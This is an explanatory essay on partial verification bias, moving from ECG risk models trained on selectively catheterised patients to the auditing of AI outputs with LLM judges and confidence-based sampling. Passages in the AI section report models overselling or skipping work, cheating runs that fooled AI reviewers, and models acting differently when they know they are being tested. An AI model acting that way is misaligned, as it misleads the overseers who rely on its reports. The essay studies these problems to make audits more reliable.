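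Call the disease that the trace cannot show U, and suppose it is equally common at every trace. For patients with a given trace, let a be the probability of testing if they have U, and b the probability if they do not. Then

odds of U among the tested = overall odds of U × a/b

odds of U among the untested = overall odds of U × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

The ratio a/b is Zhou's verification ratio, except that here it varies from trace to trace. If a is larger than b for normal traces but equal to b for abnormal ones, then among patients with normal traces, U is overrepresented in those who are tested and underrepresented in those who are not. The error therefore runs in opposite directions in these two groups.

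Schubert and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a number x between 0 and 1 represents how abnormal the trace looks. Among patients without U, the probability of disease that shows on the trace is 5% at x = 0 and 35% at x = 1. A separate clinical sign, which the model isn't given, is present in 90% of patients with U and 10% of the others. Doctors test 90% of patients with the sign. Among patients without the sign, they test 5% at x = 0, rising to 90% at x = 1.

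In the main version, U accounts for 70% of all disease. At x = 0 the formula gives a = 81.5% and b = 13.5%, so testing multiplies the odds of U by six. At x = 1 both probabilities are 90% and testing changes nothing. The total risk of disease is then:

| | Most normal trace | Most abnormal trace |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

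A model that perfectly learned the risks of tested patients would rate the most normal trace as more dangerous than the most abnormal one. Among untested patients, the most abnormal trace is the more dangerous, and the model's AUC is 0.38. Schubert and colleagues calculated these ideal scores directly from the probabilities, so neither too little data nor a poor fit caused the failure.

They also varied how selective the testing was, from testing a random half of all patients to applying the full rule above. The AUC among untested patients fell below 0.5 a little over halfway between random testing and the full rule. Under the full rule, it fell below 0.5 once U made up about 35% to 40% of all disease. A model that learned to predict only the visible disease stayed above 0.5 throughout.

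Weighting can repair the ranking, but only if the weights account for the clinical sign as well as the trace. When Schubert and colleagues estimated each patient's chance of testing from the trace alone, the AUC stayed at 0.378, because patients with the same trace got the same weight and the misleading disease rate at each trace didn't change. The AUC rose to 0.638 with the true testing probabilities, which also depend on the sign. The sign was used only to set the training weights, so the model still needed only the trace to make predictions. Hospitals that recorded why doctors ordered angiography could therefore improve a model that doesn't take those reasons as input.

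### Electrocardiogram models outside the tested group

Schubert and colleagues then studied emergency patients at an American hospital. In 2,437 visits, the patient had cardiac catheterisation, the invasive procedure used for angiography, within 10 days. In 65,854 others, the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers trained each of three existing neural networks for reading ECGs on catheterised patients to predict revascularisation (a stent or bypass operation) within 10 days.

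Untested patients have no angiography result to compare with the prediction. Schubert and colleagues instead used major adverse cardiac events within 30 days, which followed 12.7% of the untested visits:

| Model | AUC for revascularisation, catheterised patients | AUC for 30-day events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 |

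All three models did worse than chance on untested patients. If the hospital had used ECGFlow to choose which untested patients to call back, starting with the lowest scores would have worked better than starting with the highest.

To find out whether the choice of target mattered, they trained further models on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had had angiography. Each model learned to predict a different form of the syndrome. The first column below gives its AUC for that form in Chongqing, and the others give its AUC for 30-day events at the American hospital:

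| Form of disease the model learned to predict | That form, Chongqing | Events, catheterised | Events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |

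Unstable angina is reduced blood flow without detectable damage to the heart muscle, and the trace can look normal. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of unstable angina scores had an event, compared with 5.7% in the highest tenth. For the blocked-artery model, the event rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth to 30.5% in the highest. The model for the whole syndrome had high event rates at both ends of its scale, which is why its AUC was close to 0.5.

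### Other explanations for the reversal

These results fit the proposed mechanism, but they do not isolate it. For the first three models, the comparison changes both the patients (from catheterised to untested) and the outcome (from revascularisation to 30-day events). Schubert and colleagues do not report how well those models predicted 30-day events among catheterised patients, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop comes from the change of outcome.

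They did make that comparison for the Chongqing models, and it weakens the case. The unstable angina model had an AUC of 0.402 among catheterised patients, which is already worse than chance. Its AUC was a further 0.09 lower among untested patients, but that drop did not turn a useful ranking into a harmful one. The comparison is also imperfect, because catheterised patients may receive treatment that prevents later events.

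The way the Chongqing data classify patients could explain much of the unstable angina result more simply. The training data contain 7,112 ECGs from patients with the syndrome, which is the sum of 4,977 with unstable angina, 1,151 with STEMI and 984 with NSTEMI. The three categories therefore do not overlap, and a model for unstable angina is trained with every STEMI and NSTEMI ECG as a negative example. It would give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack even if doctors tested everyone.

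The published AUCs confirm that it did so in Chongqing. The model's AUC was 0.618 for unstable angina but 0.462 for the whole syndrome. Both can be true only if the model scored patients with heart attacks higher than patients without the syndrome at most 36% of the time. Retraining the model without heart attacks among the negative examples would show how much of the reversal remains.

NSTEMI also fits the theory poorly. Schubert and colleagues said beforehand that NSTEMI, like unstable angina, may be hard to detect from the trace, but the NSTEMI model did nearly as well as the models for more visible heart attacks.

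The three American models do not have this labelling problem, and neither does the model for the whole syndrome, which counted heart attacks as positive examples. Their poor results are better evidence that selection matters. But 30-day events are a proxy for missed disease. Some patients with missed disease have no event, and some events have other causes. Doctors may also avoid stents and bypass operations in frail patients. A model trained to predict revascularisation could then learn signs that a patient is fit enough for it, and frail untested patients would get low scores but die more often. All three American models were worse than chance at predicting death, with AUCs of 0.387 to 0.442. The dataset excludes some patients whose other conditions affected their eligibility for testing, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

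The heart attack models predicted the proxy fairly well in the same untested patients, so the proxy is not just noise. Therefore, whatever caused the reversal, the model's AUC of 0.77 among catheterised patients did not indicate that it would fail to identify untested patients at risk. How much of that failure comes from selective testing is still unknown.

### Limiting what could be true of untested patients

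The theory of selective labels requires much the same conditions as the older work on diagnostic tests. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when a decision-maker sees information that isn't in the recorded data, researchers can generally determine only a range for an algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, they need data to be missing at random and every kind of case to have some chance of being selected.

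Outside knowledge can narrow the range. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) applies a model with two constraints to breast cancer. The first constraint fixes the overall prevalence of the disease at a known figure. The second assumes that doctors mostly test patients according to their risk, and that any departures from this are related only to a limited set of recorded features. Both constraints improved the estimates on synthetic data. Prevalence alone would not correct the ECG simulation, because it fixes the average risk of untested patients without indicating which of them are ill. That information has to come from the assumption about doctors' behaviour, which is much harder to check than a prevalence figure.

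## How checking only easy AI outputs resembles partial verification, and how it differs

A team that checks only some of an AI system's outputs, mostly the easy ones, is running a partially verified study. The parts correspond as follows:

| Medicine | AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Patient | One output, such as an answer, a proof or a piece of code |
| Disease | An error in the output |
| Prevalence | Error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong |
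| Index test | An automated checker, or the model's own stated confidence |
| Reference standard | Expert review, a proof checker or an experiment |
| Sensitivity | Share of wrong outputs that the checker flags |
| Specificity | Share of correct outputs that the checker does not flag |

Many AI papers use the opposite convention, in which sensitivity is the share of correct answers that a checker accepts.

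An LLM judge, a language model used to check whether another model's output is correct, is the index test when researchers compare its verdicts with expert review. It becomes the reference standard when a developer treats its verdicts as the truth, so its mistakes go uncounted.

Medical researchers usually want to know a test's sensitivity and specificity, whereas AI evaluators more often want the error rate, which partial verification also distorts.

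### Checking easy outputs reverses the usual selection

Doctors mostly verify patients who look ill, so verified patients are sicker than average and the prevalence calculated from them alone is too high. A team that checks only easy AI outputs will probably find fewer errors than average, so the error rate calculated from those outputs alone will be too low.

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives a reason to expect this. His "verifier's law" states that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, because training needs many rounds of fast and reliable feedback. Models should therefore make fewer errors on tasks whose outputs people can check easily. However, outputs that are easy to check can still be hard to produce, as with a Sudoku solution. If most of the easily checked outputs are solutions to very hard puzzles,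 they could contain more errors than average.

Some AI checking also focuses on suspicious cases, as medical verification often does. *VERDI* (2026) describes a method that selects an LLM judge's doubtful verdicts for human review. On one task it flagged 17.6% of the verdicts, which included 71% of the errors. The published figures imply that about 13% of all verdicts were wrong, compared with 54% of the flagged ones. A team that calculated the judge's error rate from the reviewed cases alone would overstate it fourfold.

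### A thousand outputs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are easy to check and 400 are hard to check. If 5% of the easy outputs and 30% of the hard ones are wrong, there are 30 errors among the easy outputs and 120 among the hard ones, for an overall error rate of 15%.

A team has 600 easy AI outputs and 400 hard ones. It checks 480 of the easy outputs, chosen at random, and finds 24 errors. It checks 20 of the hard ones, also chosen at random, and finds 6. The naive error rate is 30 of 500, or 6%. The team corrects this with the Begg–Greenes method, using difficulty in place of the test result. Applying the 5% error rate found among easy outputs to all 600, and the 30% found among hard outputs to all 400, gives an estimated 150 errors, or 15%.

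The corrected figure depends heavily on the 20 hard outputs:

| Errors found in 20 hard outputs | Naive error rate | Reweighted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.4% | 9% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 15% |
| 9 | 6.6% | 21% |

About one sample in five would contain either three or fewer hard errors or nine or more. The naive figure hardly changes, so a team that repeated the audit could easily mistake that stability for accuracy.

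The variance formula that Choi and colleagues use for such samples gives a 95% interval of 15% plus or minus about 8 percentage points, and the hard outputs account for more than 99% of the variance. Even if a hard check costs ten times as much as an easy one, the same budget would cover 130 easy outputs and 55 hard ones, which would narrow the interval to plus or minus about 5 points.

Now suppose the team checks all 600 easy outputs and no hard ones, and finds 30 errors. The naive error rate is 5%, but the true rate across all outputs could be anywhere from 3%, if every hard output is correct, to 43%, if every hard output is wrong. Choi and colleagues give a general formula for these limits. The gap between them always equals the share of outputs that nobody checked, so further work on the easy outputs cannot narrow it.

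### Measuring the checker instead of the model

The effect on a checker's measured accuracy depends on what the checker responds to. Suppose the 400 hard outputs are also the ones on which the model states low confidence, and the team treats low confidence as a warning sign. Among all 1,000 outputs, this sign flags 120 of 150 errors, a sensitivity of 80%, and clears 570 of 850 correct outputs, a specificity of 67%. Among the 500 outputs that the team checked, it flags 6 of 30 errors, a naive sensitivity of 20%, and clears 456 of 470 correct outputs, a naive specificity of 97%. Partial verification makes a useful warning sign look almost worthless here, whereas in most of the medical examples it made a test look better at finding disease than it was.

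An LLM judge can behave differently. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 language models as checkers of one another's answers. The checkers were better at recognising correct answers on easy problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. (Zhou and colleagues measured how hard a problem is to solve, which may differ from how hard its answer is to check.)

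To see what this does to an audit, suppose a judge flags 60% of wrong outputs whatever their difficulty, 10% of correct easy outputs and 25% of correct hard ones. It then flags 217 of the 1,000 outputs. A team that knows the judge's accuracy can work back to the error rate:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Choi and colleagues use an equivalent formula, based on 1978 work on medical screening tests. With the judge's overall false-alarm rate of 15% (127 of 850), the formula gives the correct error rate, which is also 15%. But if the team measured the judge on easy outputs alone, it would use a false-alarm rate of 10% and get an error rate of 23%. Checking only easy outputs therefore gives an error rate that is too low (5%) when the team counts errors directly and too high (23%) when it uses the judge. The direction of the medical bias doesn't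 predict the direction of either error.

### Whether anyone recorded the difficulty

Reweighting works if the team recorded the difficulty of every output and checked a random sample at every level. The measure of difficulty doesn't have to be accurate. Choi and colleagues group outputs by the model's stated confidence, and their estimates are valid even when the model is badly overconfident, because they use confidence only to form the groups. If the groups have similar error rates, grouping adds little precision, but the estimate is still unbiased.

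If reviewers skipped outputs that looked hard and nobody recorded which ones those were, the data are missing not at random. The team has 500 checked outputs with 30 errors and no weights to apply. Information related to difficulty may help much less than expected. Suppose the team knows the length of each output, and that 70% of hard outputs are long, compared with 20% of easy ones. Reweighting by length raises the estimated error rate only from 6% to 6.5%. Long outputs have a much higher error rate than short ones, but 87% of the long outputs that reviewers checked were easy, so most of the difference doesn't show up in the checked sample.

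Some hard outputs may be impossible to check. Weighting then fails for the same reason it fails for patients whom doctors never verify, and the team has to rely on the wide limits or on outside information. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two kinds of stand-in for research on such tasks. One is a task that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot, so that researchers can test non-expert reviewers against the expert's answer. The other is a research problem that people solved after the model's training cutoff.

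If the team estimated from such stand-ins that between 20% and 40% of the hard outputs are wrong, the overall error rate would be between 11% and 19%, a much narrower range than 3% to 43%. But the team would have to assume that the model does about as well on the real tasks as on the stand-ins. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, researchers cannot directly measure whether performance carries over to a task they cannot evaluate.

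A team that only wants to choose between two systems may need very few checks, and they don't have to be random. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, give an exact rule for when to stop. The team can stop once the trailing system could not win even if every unchecked answer favoured it as much as possible. Items on which both systems give the same answer cannot affect the comparison, so the team doesn't need to check them.

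Bui and Mai applied this to 48 forecast reports on electricity demand in Singapore. Two review procedures gave different answers on only five reports, and checking those five proved that the procedures were equally accurate. Checking all 48 showed that each procedure was right on only eight. The five checks were enough to compare the procedures, but not to show how often both were wrong.

### Errors that survive the checks

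Developers use the results of checks to train AI models, so earlier checks change the models that are checked later, whereas examining one patient does not change another patient's tumour. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that this training concentrates the remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument concerns AI agents that do AI safety research, and it does not require the agents to sabotage anything.

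A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in every 1,000 outputs, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Training then removes every kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 18 |
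| Errors that reviewers catch | 92 | 11 |
| Sensitivity of the review | 77% | 39% |

The model's errors have fallen from 120 to 28. But the reviewers now miss most of them, although they are as careful as before. A team that still relied on the old sensitivity of 77% would estimate that the model makes about 14 errors, half the true number. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that training adds no new subtle errors, but training might add them if it rewards outputs for looking right.

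A more capable model's errors can also be harder to catch. On maths problems, one of the checkers that Zhou and colleagues tested rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. The study used GPT-4o and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer systems. Still, a team should not assume that a checker validated on one model will do as well on the next.

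Some practical evidence suggests that AI errors are concentrated where checking is hard. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work or skipped parts of it, mostly on larger tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. It also reports that AI reviewers' ratings could correlate poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. This evidence is mainly one researcher's experience with unusually difficult tasks. He thought there was about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on similar tasks, but that it would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

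The same account describes write-ups that persuaded AI reviewers that a model had done something it hadn't. A reviewer of AI work often starts by reading the model's own description of what it did, which makes the review less independent than in the Ugandan heart study, where the experts did not know the screening results.

Models may also behave differently when tested. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Test outputs may then have fewer errors than outputs from ordinary use, and no reweighting of the test outputs can correct for that. Reviewers can reduce the problem by sampling ordinary work after the model has finished it, since the model cannot know which outputs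 they will choose. The model may still recognise the kinds of task that people usually check.

### When there is no reference standard

The medical methods assume that each unverified patient has a true disease status that a better test could reveal. Some AI outputs have nothing comparable. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where the criteria for success are unclear and experts may disagree. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much laboratory tests of an AI system reveal about how it will behave once people rely on it.

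A team can record experts' verdict on such an output as if it were a biopsy result. But if the experts share a mistaken belief, reviewing a larger random sample will only give a more precise estimate of their opinion.

Diagnostic studies can usually verify patients one at a time, but an important conclusion in AI research may rest on many outputs together, so checking each output separately can also miss errors in how they fit together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is safe. Each paper may be sound on its own, yet all ten may depend on the same unproven assumption. A reader who treats them as independent would be far too confident, and even a perfect check of each paper's stated results would not reveal the problem.

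### Why outputs can be easier to audit than patients

In other respects an AI team is much better placed than a hospital. Asking an expert to read a random sample of hard proofs takes time and money, but it doesn't injure anyone, as a random sample of biopsies would. The team can therefore choose the probability that each output is verified, which makes the missing-at-random assumption true by design.

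Some checks are exceptions because they involve letting the AI act in the real world. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers cannot safely put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does.

AI outputs also remain available for later checking, whereas a patient who went home without a biopsy may have moved away or been treated since. A team that forgot to record difficulty can return to all 1,000 outputs, sort them by difficulty and draw a new sample. Several experts can check the same output without knowing one another's verdicts, which gives an estimate of how often the reference standard is wrong.

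The team can also run the model again. Zhou and colleagues collected 64 answers to each problem from every model, which showed how often each model solved it. If a question has only one correct answer and two of the model's answers disagree, the team knows without an expert that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake. The team might also ask the model to redo the work in a form that is easier to check, such as a proof that software can verify. That would establish whether the new version is correct, but the original could still contain an error.

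### Is checking easier than producing?

One reply is that the group of uncheckable outputs may be small, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding it. Wei gives the example of a website that takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. People can also make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a good set of software tests, which lets a reviewer check thousands of solutions almost instantly.

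But Wei also gives examples of tasks where checking an answer takes longer than producing it. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it improves people's health would take years.

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking mathematical proofs is easier than writing them. Experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models had written to recent competition problems. Each model then checked its own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which Pandit and colleagues take as a sign that checking is easier.

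This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a checker that accepts every step gets a score equal to the share of steps that are correct. The comparison therefore shows only that the models did better than accepting everything, and some of the other checkers in the study barely did. The published scores imply that Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of correct steps but caught only about 10% of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models that wrote the solutions, caught about 44%.

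The disagreement extends beyond mathematics. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) rejects the view, which it attributes to Christiano, that checking is generally easy. Its main example is household goods. It argues that most of them have flaws that make the owner's life worse but buyers never notice, because they don't know what to look for. One commenter replies that a buyer doesn't need the best possible product, only one worth having, and that civilisation depends on people successfully delegating work they could not do themselves.

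Another commenter separates outputs that a reviewer knows they cannot follow from outputs that a reviewer confidently approves despite a hidden flaw. This distinction is more useful to a statistician because when a reviewer admits they cannot follow a proof, the team knows a verdict is missing and can calculate how much it might matter. A wrong approval adds a false "correct" to the data, as the telephone follow-up did for patients with fractures. The commenter thinks good reviewers rarely make such mistakes, but if training does push errors towards what reviewers overlook, wrong approvals will make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

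People disagree about how far this has already happened. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argued that people could still understand what the models of its time were doing by reviewing their work directly, although AI help was sometimes useful for long transcripts. Christiano's position in November 2026 was more cautious than the one attributed to him in 2024. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

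## Experiments and audits on AI outputs with partial checking

In most tests of these corrections on AI outputs, researchers take questions they already have answers to and hide some of the answers. The few audits of real outputs show problems that these simulations leave out.

### Sampling within confidence levels

Choi and colleagues used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with a complete answer key. Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was correct. The researchers sorted each model's answers into at most five confidence bands, merging neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 answers. A simulated reviewer then checked a random sample from every band. To estimate overall accuracy, the researchers weighted each band's accuracy by its share of all answers. This applies the Begg–Greenes idea with confidence in place of the test result.

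They repeated the audit 5,000 times at each of five budgets. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54% of the questions correctly, and the estimates averaged almost exactly that. With 200 checks, the typical (root-mean-square) error depended on how the reviewer divided them:

| Division of 200 checks | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Equally among the bands | 4.56 |
| In proportion to the size of each band | 2.46 |
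| Best possible division, which requires the hidden answers | 2.41 |

By the standard formula for a proportion, 200 answers drawn at random without bands would have a typical error of 2.76 points. Proportional division therefore needs about a fifth fewer checks for the same precision. Equal division is worse than ignoring confidence, since its 200 checks are only about as precise as 75 drawn at random. GPT-5.5's answers were concentrated in a few bands, so equal division spent many checks on bands that hardly affect the total. For example, if one of five bands held 80% of the answers and 85% of those were correct, 40 checks there would leave an error of about 4.5 points from that band alone.

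Choi and colleagues also give a guarantee, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that holds whatever the accuracy in each band. It is very cautious, requiring about 740 checks with proportional division for a 95% chance of being within five points, although 200 were enough for GPT-5.5.

The models' stated confidence was often badly wrong. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy reached 59.6 points. These errors in confidence don't bias the audit, for the reason given in the previous section.

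The design guaranteed the lack of bias, since the simulated reviewer always sampled at random within each band. The full answers were known, and checking one meant comparing two letters, so all the questions were equally easy to check. The experiment is good evidence about how many checks a well-planned audit needs, but it does not test what happens when real reviewers skip the answers they find hard.

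### Correcting an error rate measured by a judge

The formula that the previous section used to correct an LLM judge's results has a short derivation. Write e for the true error rate, Se for the judge's sensitivity, f for its false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that it flags) and F for the share of all outputs that it flags. Every flagged output is either wrong or correct, so

F = e·Se + (1 − e)·f

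Subtracting f from both sides gives F − f = e·(Se − f), and therefore

e = (F − f) / (Se − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula. Its denominator, Se − f, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags correct and wrong outputs equally often.

Without the correction, whether the score is too high or too low depends on the model's true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score is right only for a model with 75% accuracy, and is too high for weaker models and too low for stronger ones.

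The team estimates Se and f from a calibration set, a group of outputs that both a person and the judge have checked. With m₁ wrong and m₀ correct outputs in that set, and n outputs that only the judge has checked, the approximate variance is

variance of e = [F(1 − F)/n + e²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − e)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / J²

Running the judge on more outputs reduces only the first term. The other two depend on how many outputs people have checked.

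The calibration set doesn't need to have the same error rate as the other outputs, just as a case-control study of a diagnostic test doesn't need to have the same disease prevalence as the population. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the corrected estimate remained unbiased when accuracy was 50% in the test set and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. But the judge must flag the same share of wrong outputs in both sets, and the same share of correct outputs. This condition can fail if the calibration cases are easier.

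The previous section's 1,000 outputs show how. The true error rate was 15%, and the judge flagged 217 outputs:

| Calibration cases | Se used | f used | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Correct outputs are easier to recognise | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| Errors are easier to catch | 80% | 15% | 10% |
| Both | 80% | 10% | 17% |

The last estimate is close to the truth only because two mistakes nearly cancel. A team that had calibrated its judge only on easy outputs would not know which of these rows described its situation.

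The formula also magnifies any mismatch because it divides by J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies a mismatch by about eleven.

This matters most when a team compares two models and calibrates the judge on only one of them. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected estimate of the difference in accuracy was negative with high confidence, when the true difference was positive. In some of his simulations, the shared correction did worse than no correction. Calibrating the judge separately for each model avoids this, but loses much of the saving in human labour.

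### How judges perform on harder questions

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that judge accuracy changes with difficulty, though not always in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognised correct answers less often on hard problems but showed no clear trend in catching wrong ones. They gave each judge four correct and four wrong answers per problem where possible, so a larger share of wrong answers on hard problems can't explain the pattern. It corresponds to the second row of the table, where the estimated error rate is too high.

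*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a judge's rates of accepting correct and wrong answers both varied with difficulty, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65 respectively. On software repairs, an LLM checker was more lenient on easy issues. A team that calibrated such a checker on easy issues would underestimate how many errors it catches on hard issues and how often it raises false alarms on them. Both mistakes would make the corrected error rate too high. Modelling the checker's rates separately for each issue reduced the forecast error from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points.

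According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checkers used in AI training, general language models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose about 8.

Despite this, researchers sometimes validate a judge only where validation is easy. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, used GPT-5 to decide whether a model's answer matched the official one. The researchers compared GPT-5's verdicts with those of a simple matching rule, which worked only for the 227 of 339 questions with whole-number answers. The rule could find a final answer in only 74.1% of the models' responses to those questions (70,431 of 95,072). GPT-5 and the rule agreed on 99.31% of the responses where it found one.

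If the other 112 questions had as many responses each, the rule checked about half of the judge's work, and the 99.31% figure covers only that easier half. The unchecked half contained answers that were not whole numbers and responses in which the rule could find no answer, so the judge may have made more mistakes there. However, the judge was given the official answer, which makes the task much easier than judging a proof.

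The judge was more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements and stricter in 132, although the paper concludes that it showed no systematic tendency to accept or reject. The net effect on measured accuracy was small, about 0.3 percentage points.

### Wrong answers that judges accept

AI judges often accept wrong answers more than they reject correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a judge on competition mathematics with 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections. Another model in the same review erred the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. Adding more judges may not help much because they tend to make the same mistakes; nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent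 ones.

Models missed most of their own errors when they checked their answers to questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five sets of questions. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh session, judged whether the answer was correct. On average the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, which means their sensitivity for detecting errors was 29%.

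When all six models judged the same wrong answers with authorship hidden, each was more likely to accept its own. After adjustment for each model's general leniency and how hard its errors were to spot, the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors as for other models' errors.

When the model solved the problem again without seeing its first answer, as a check on that answer, the new answer repeated the original mistake or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. A more specific check worked better. The model identified a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then examined the image for that detail with both answers hidden. This lowered the rate at which wrong answers were accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer.

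Errors also persisted when a model used its own verdicts as feedback. After five rounds of revision, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and still accepted by the model. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected. All six models tested were fairly small open models, so the percentages probably don't apply to the strongest current systems. But models' tendency to repeat their own mistakes is still a good reason not to use a model as its own reference standard.

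### When a judge saves human work

Choi and colleagues calculated whether calibrating an AI judge takes fewer human checks than measuring the error rate directly. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, for 56 pairings. The judge reduced the number of human checks in only 6 pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro.

Judges with high overall accuracy did not always reduce human checking. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as a direct audit. A judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time. In the best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the judge reduced human checks by about 31%. Even this overstates the savings, because the calculation leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers for the calibration set.

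The variance formula shows how good a judge must be. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, and its verdicts cost nothing, it saves human checks only above these levels:

| Model's error rate | Accuracy the judge needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% |

When errors are rare, the judge must be about as reliable as the model it judges. Lee and colleagues reached a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human checks alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the older GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

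These results understate how useful judges are, because the Rogan–Gladen formula uses their verdicts inefficiently. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared it with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average verdict on all outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts (human minus judge) on a random sample. They prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

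For yes-or-no verdicts, the most efficient version amounts to the Begg–Greenes calculation, with the judge's verdict as the test result. For the judge in the 1,000-output example, Rogan–Gladen needs about 5.6 times as many human checks as a direct audit, while weighting by verdict needs about 15% fewer than a direct audit. Weighting can help less when the judge is poor, but in a reasonably large sample the estimate is no worse than one that ignores the judge.

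The efficient method requires people to check a random sample of the same outputs, or separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged ones. Rogan–Gladen is better when the team has an older calibration set with a different error rate, provided the judge behaves the same way on both sets. Neither method is reliable if reviewers chose the easy outputs and nobody recorded difficulty.

### A recommender audit with negative error rates

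Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had four language models recommend films, toys and local businesses. The audit measured how often the models recommended items that were not in the catalogue. An LLM judge decided whether each title matched a catalogue entry, and a person checked 201 titles.

An earlier round of human checking had repeated the classic medical mistake. The reviewer chose from candidates supplied by the automatic matcher under test. If the matcher had missed the right entry, the reviewer never saw it, so the matcher appeared to find every match, even in the catalogue where it made the most mistakes. Ravikumar discarded those labels and found candidates more independently.

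The new labels showed that the judge was wrong about 2.3% of the films, 7.5% of the businesses and 21.8% of the toys. The published figures imply 8 wrong acceptances and 9 wrong rejections among 78 toy titles. These errors almost cancelled out, so the measured rate for toys was off by only about one point.

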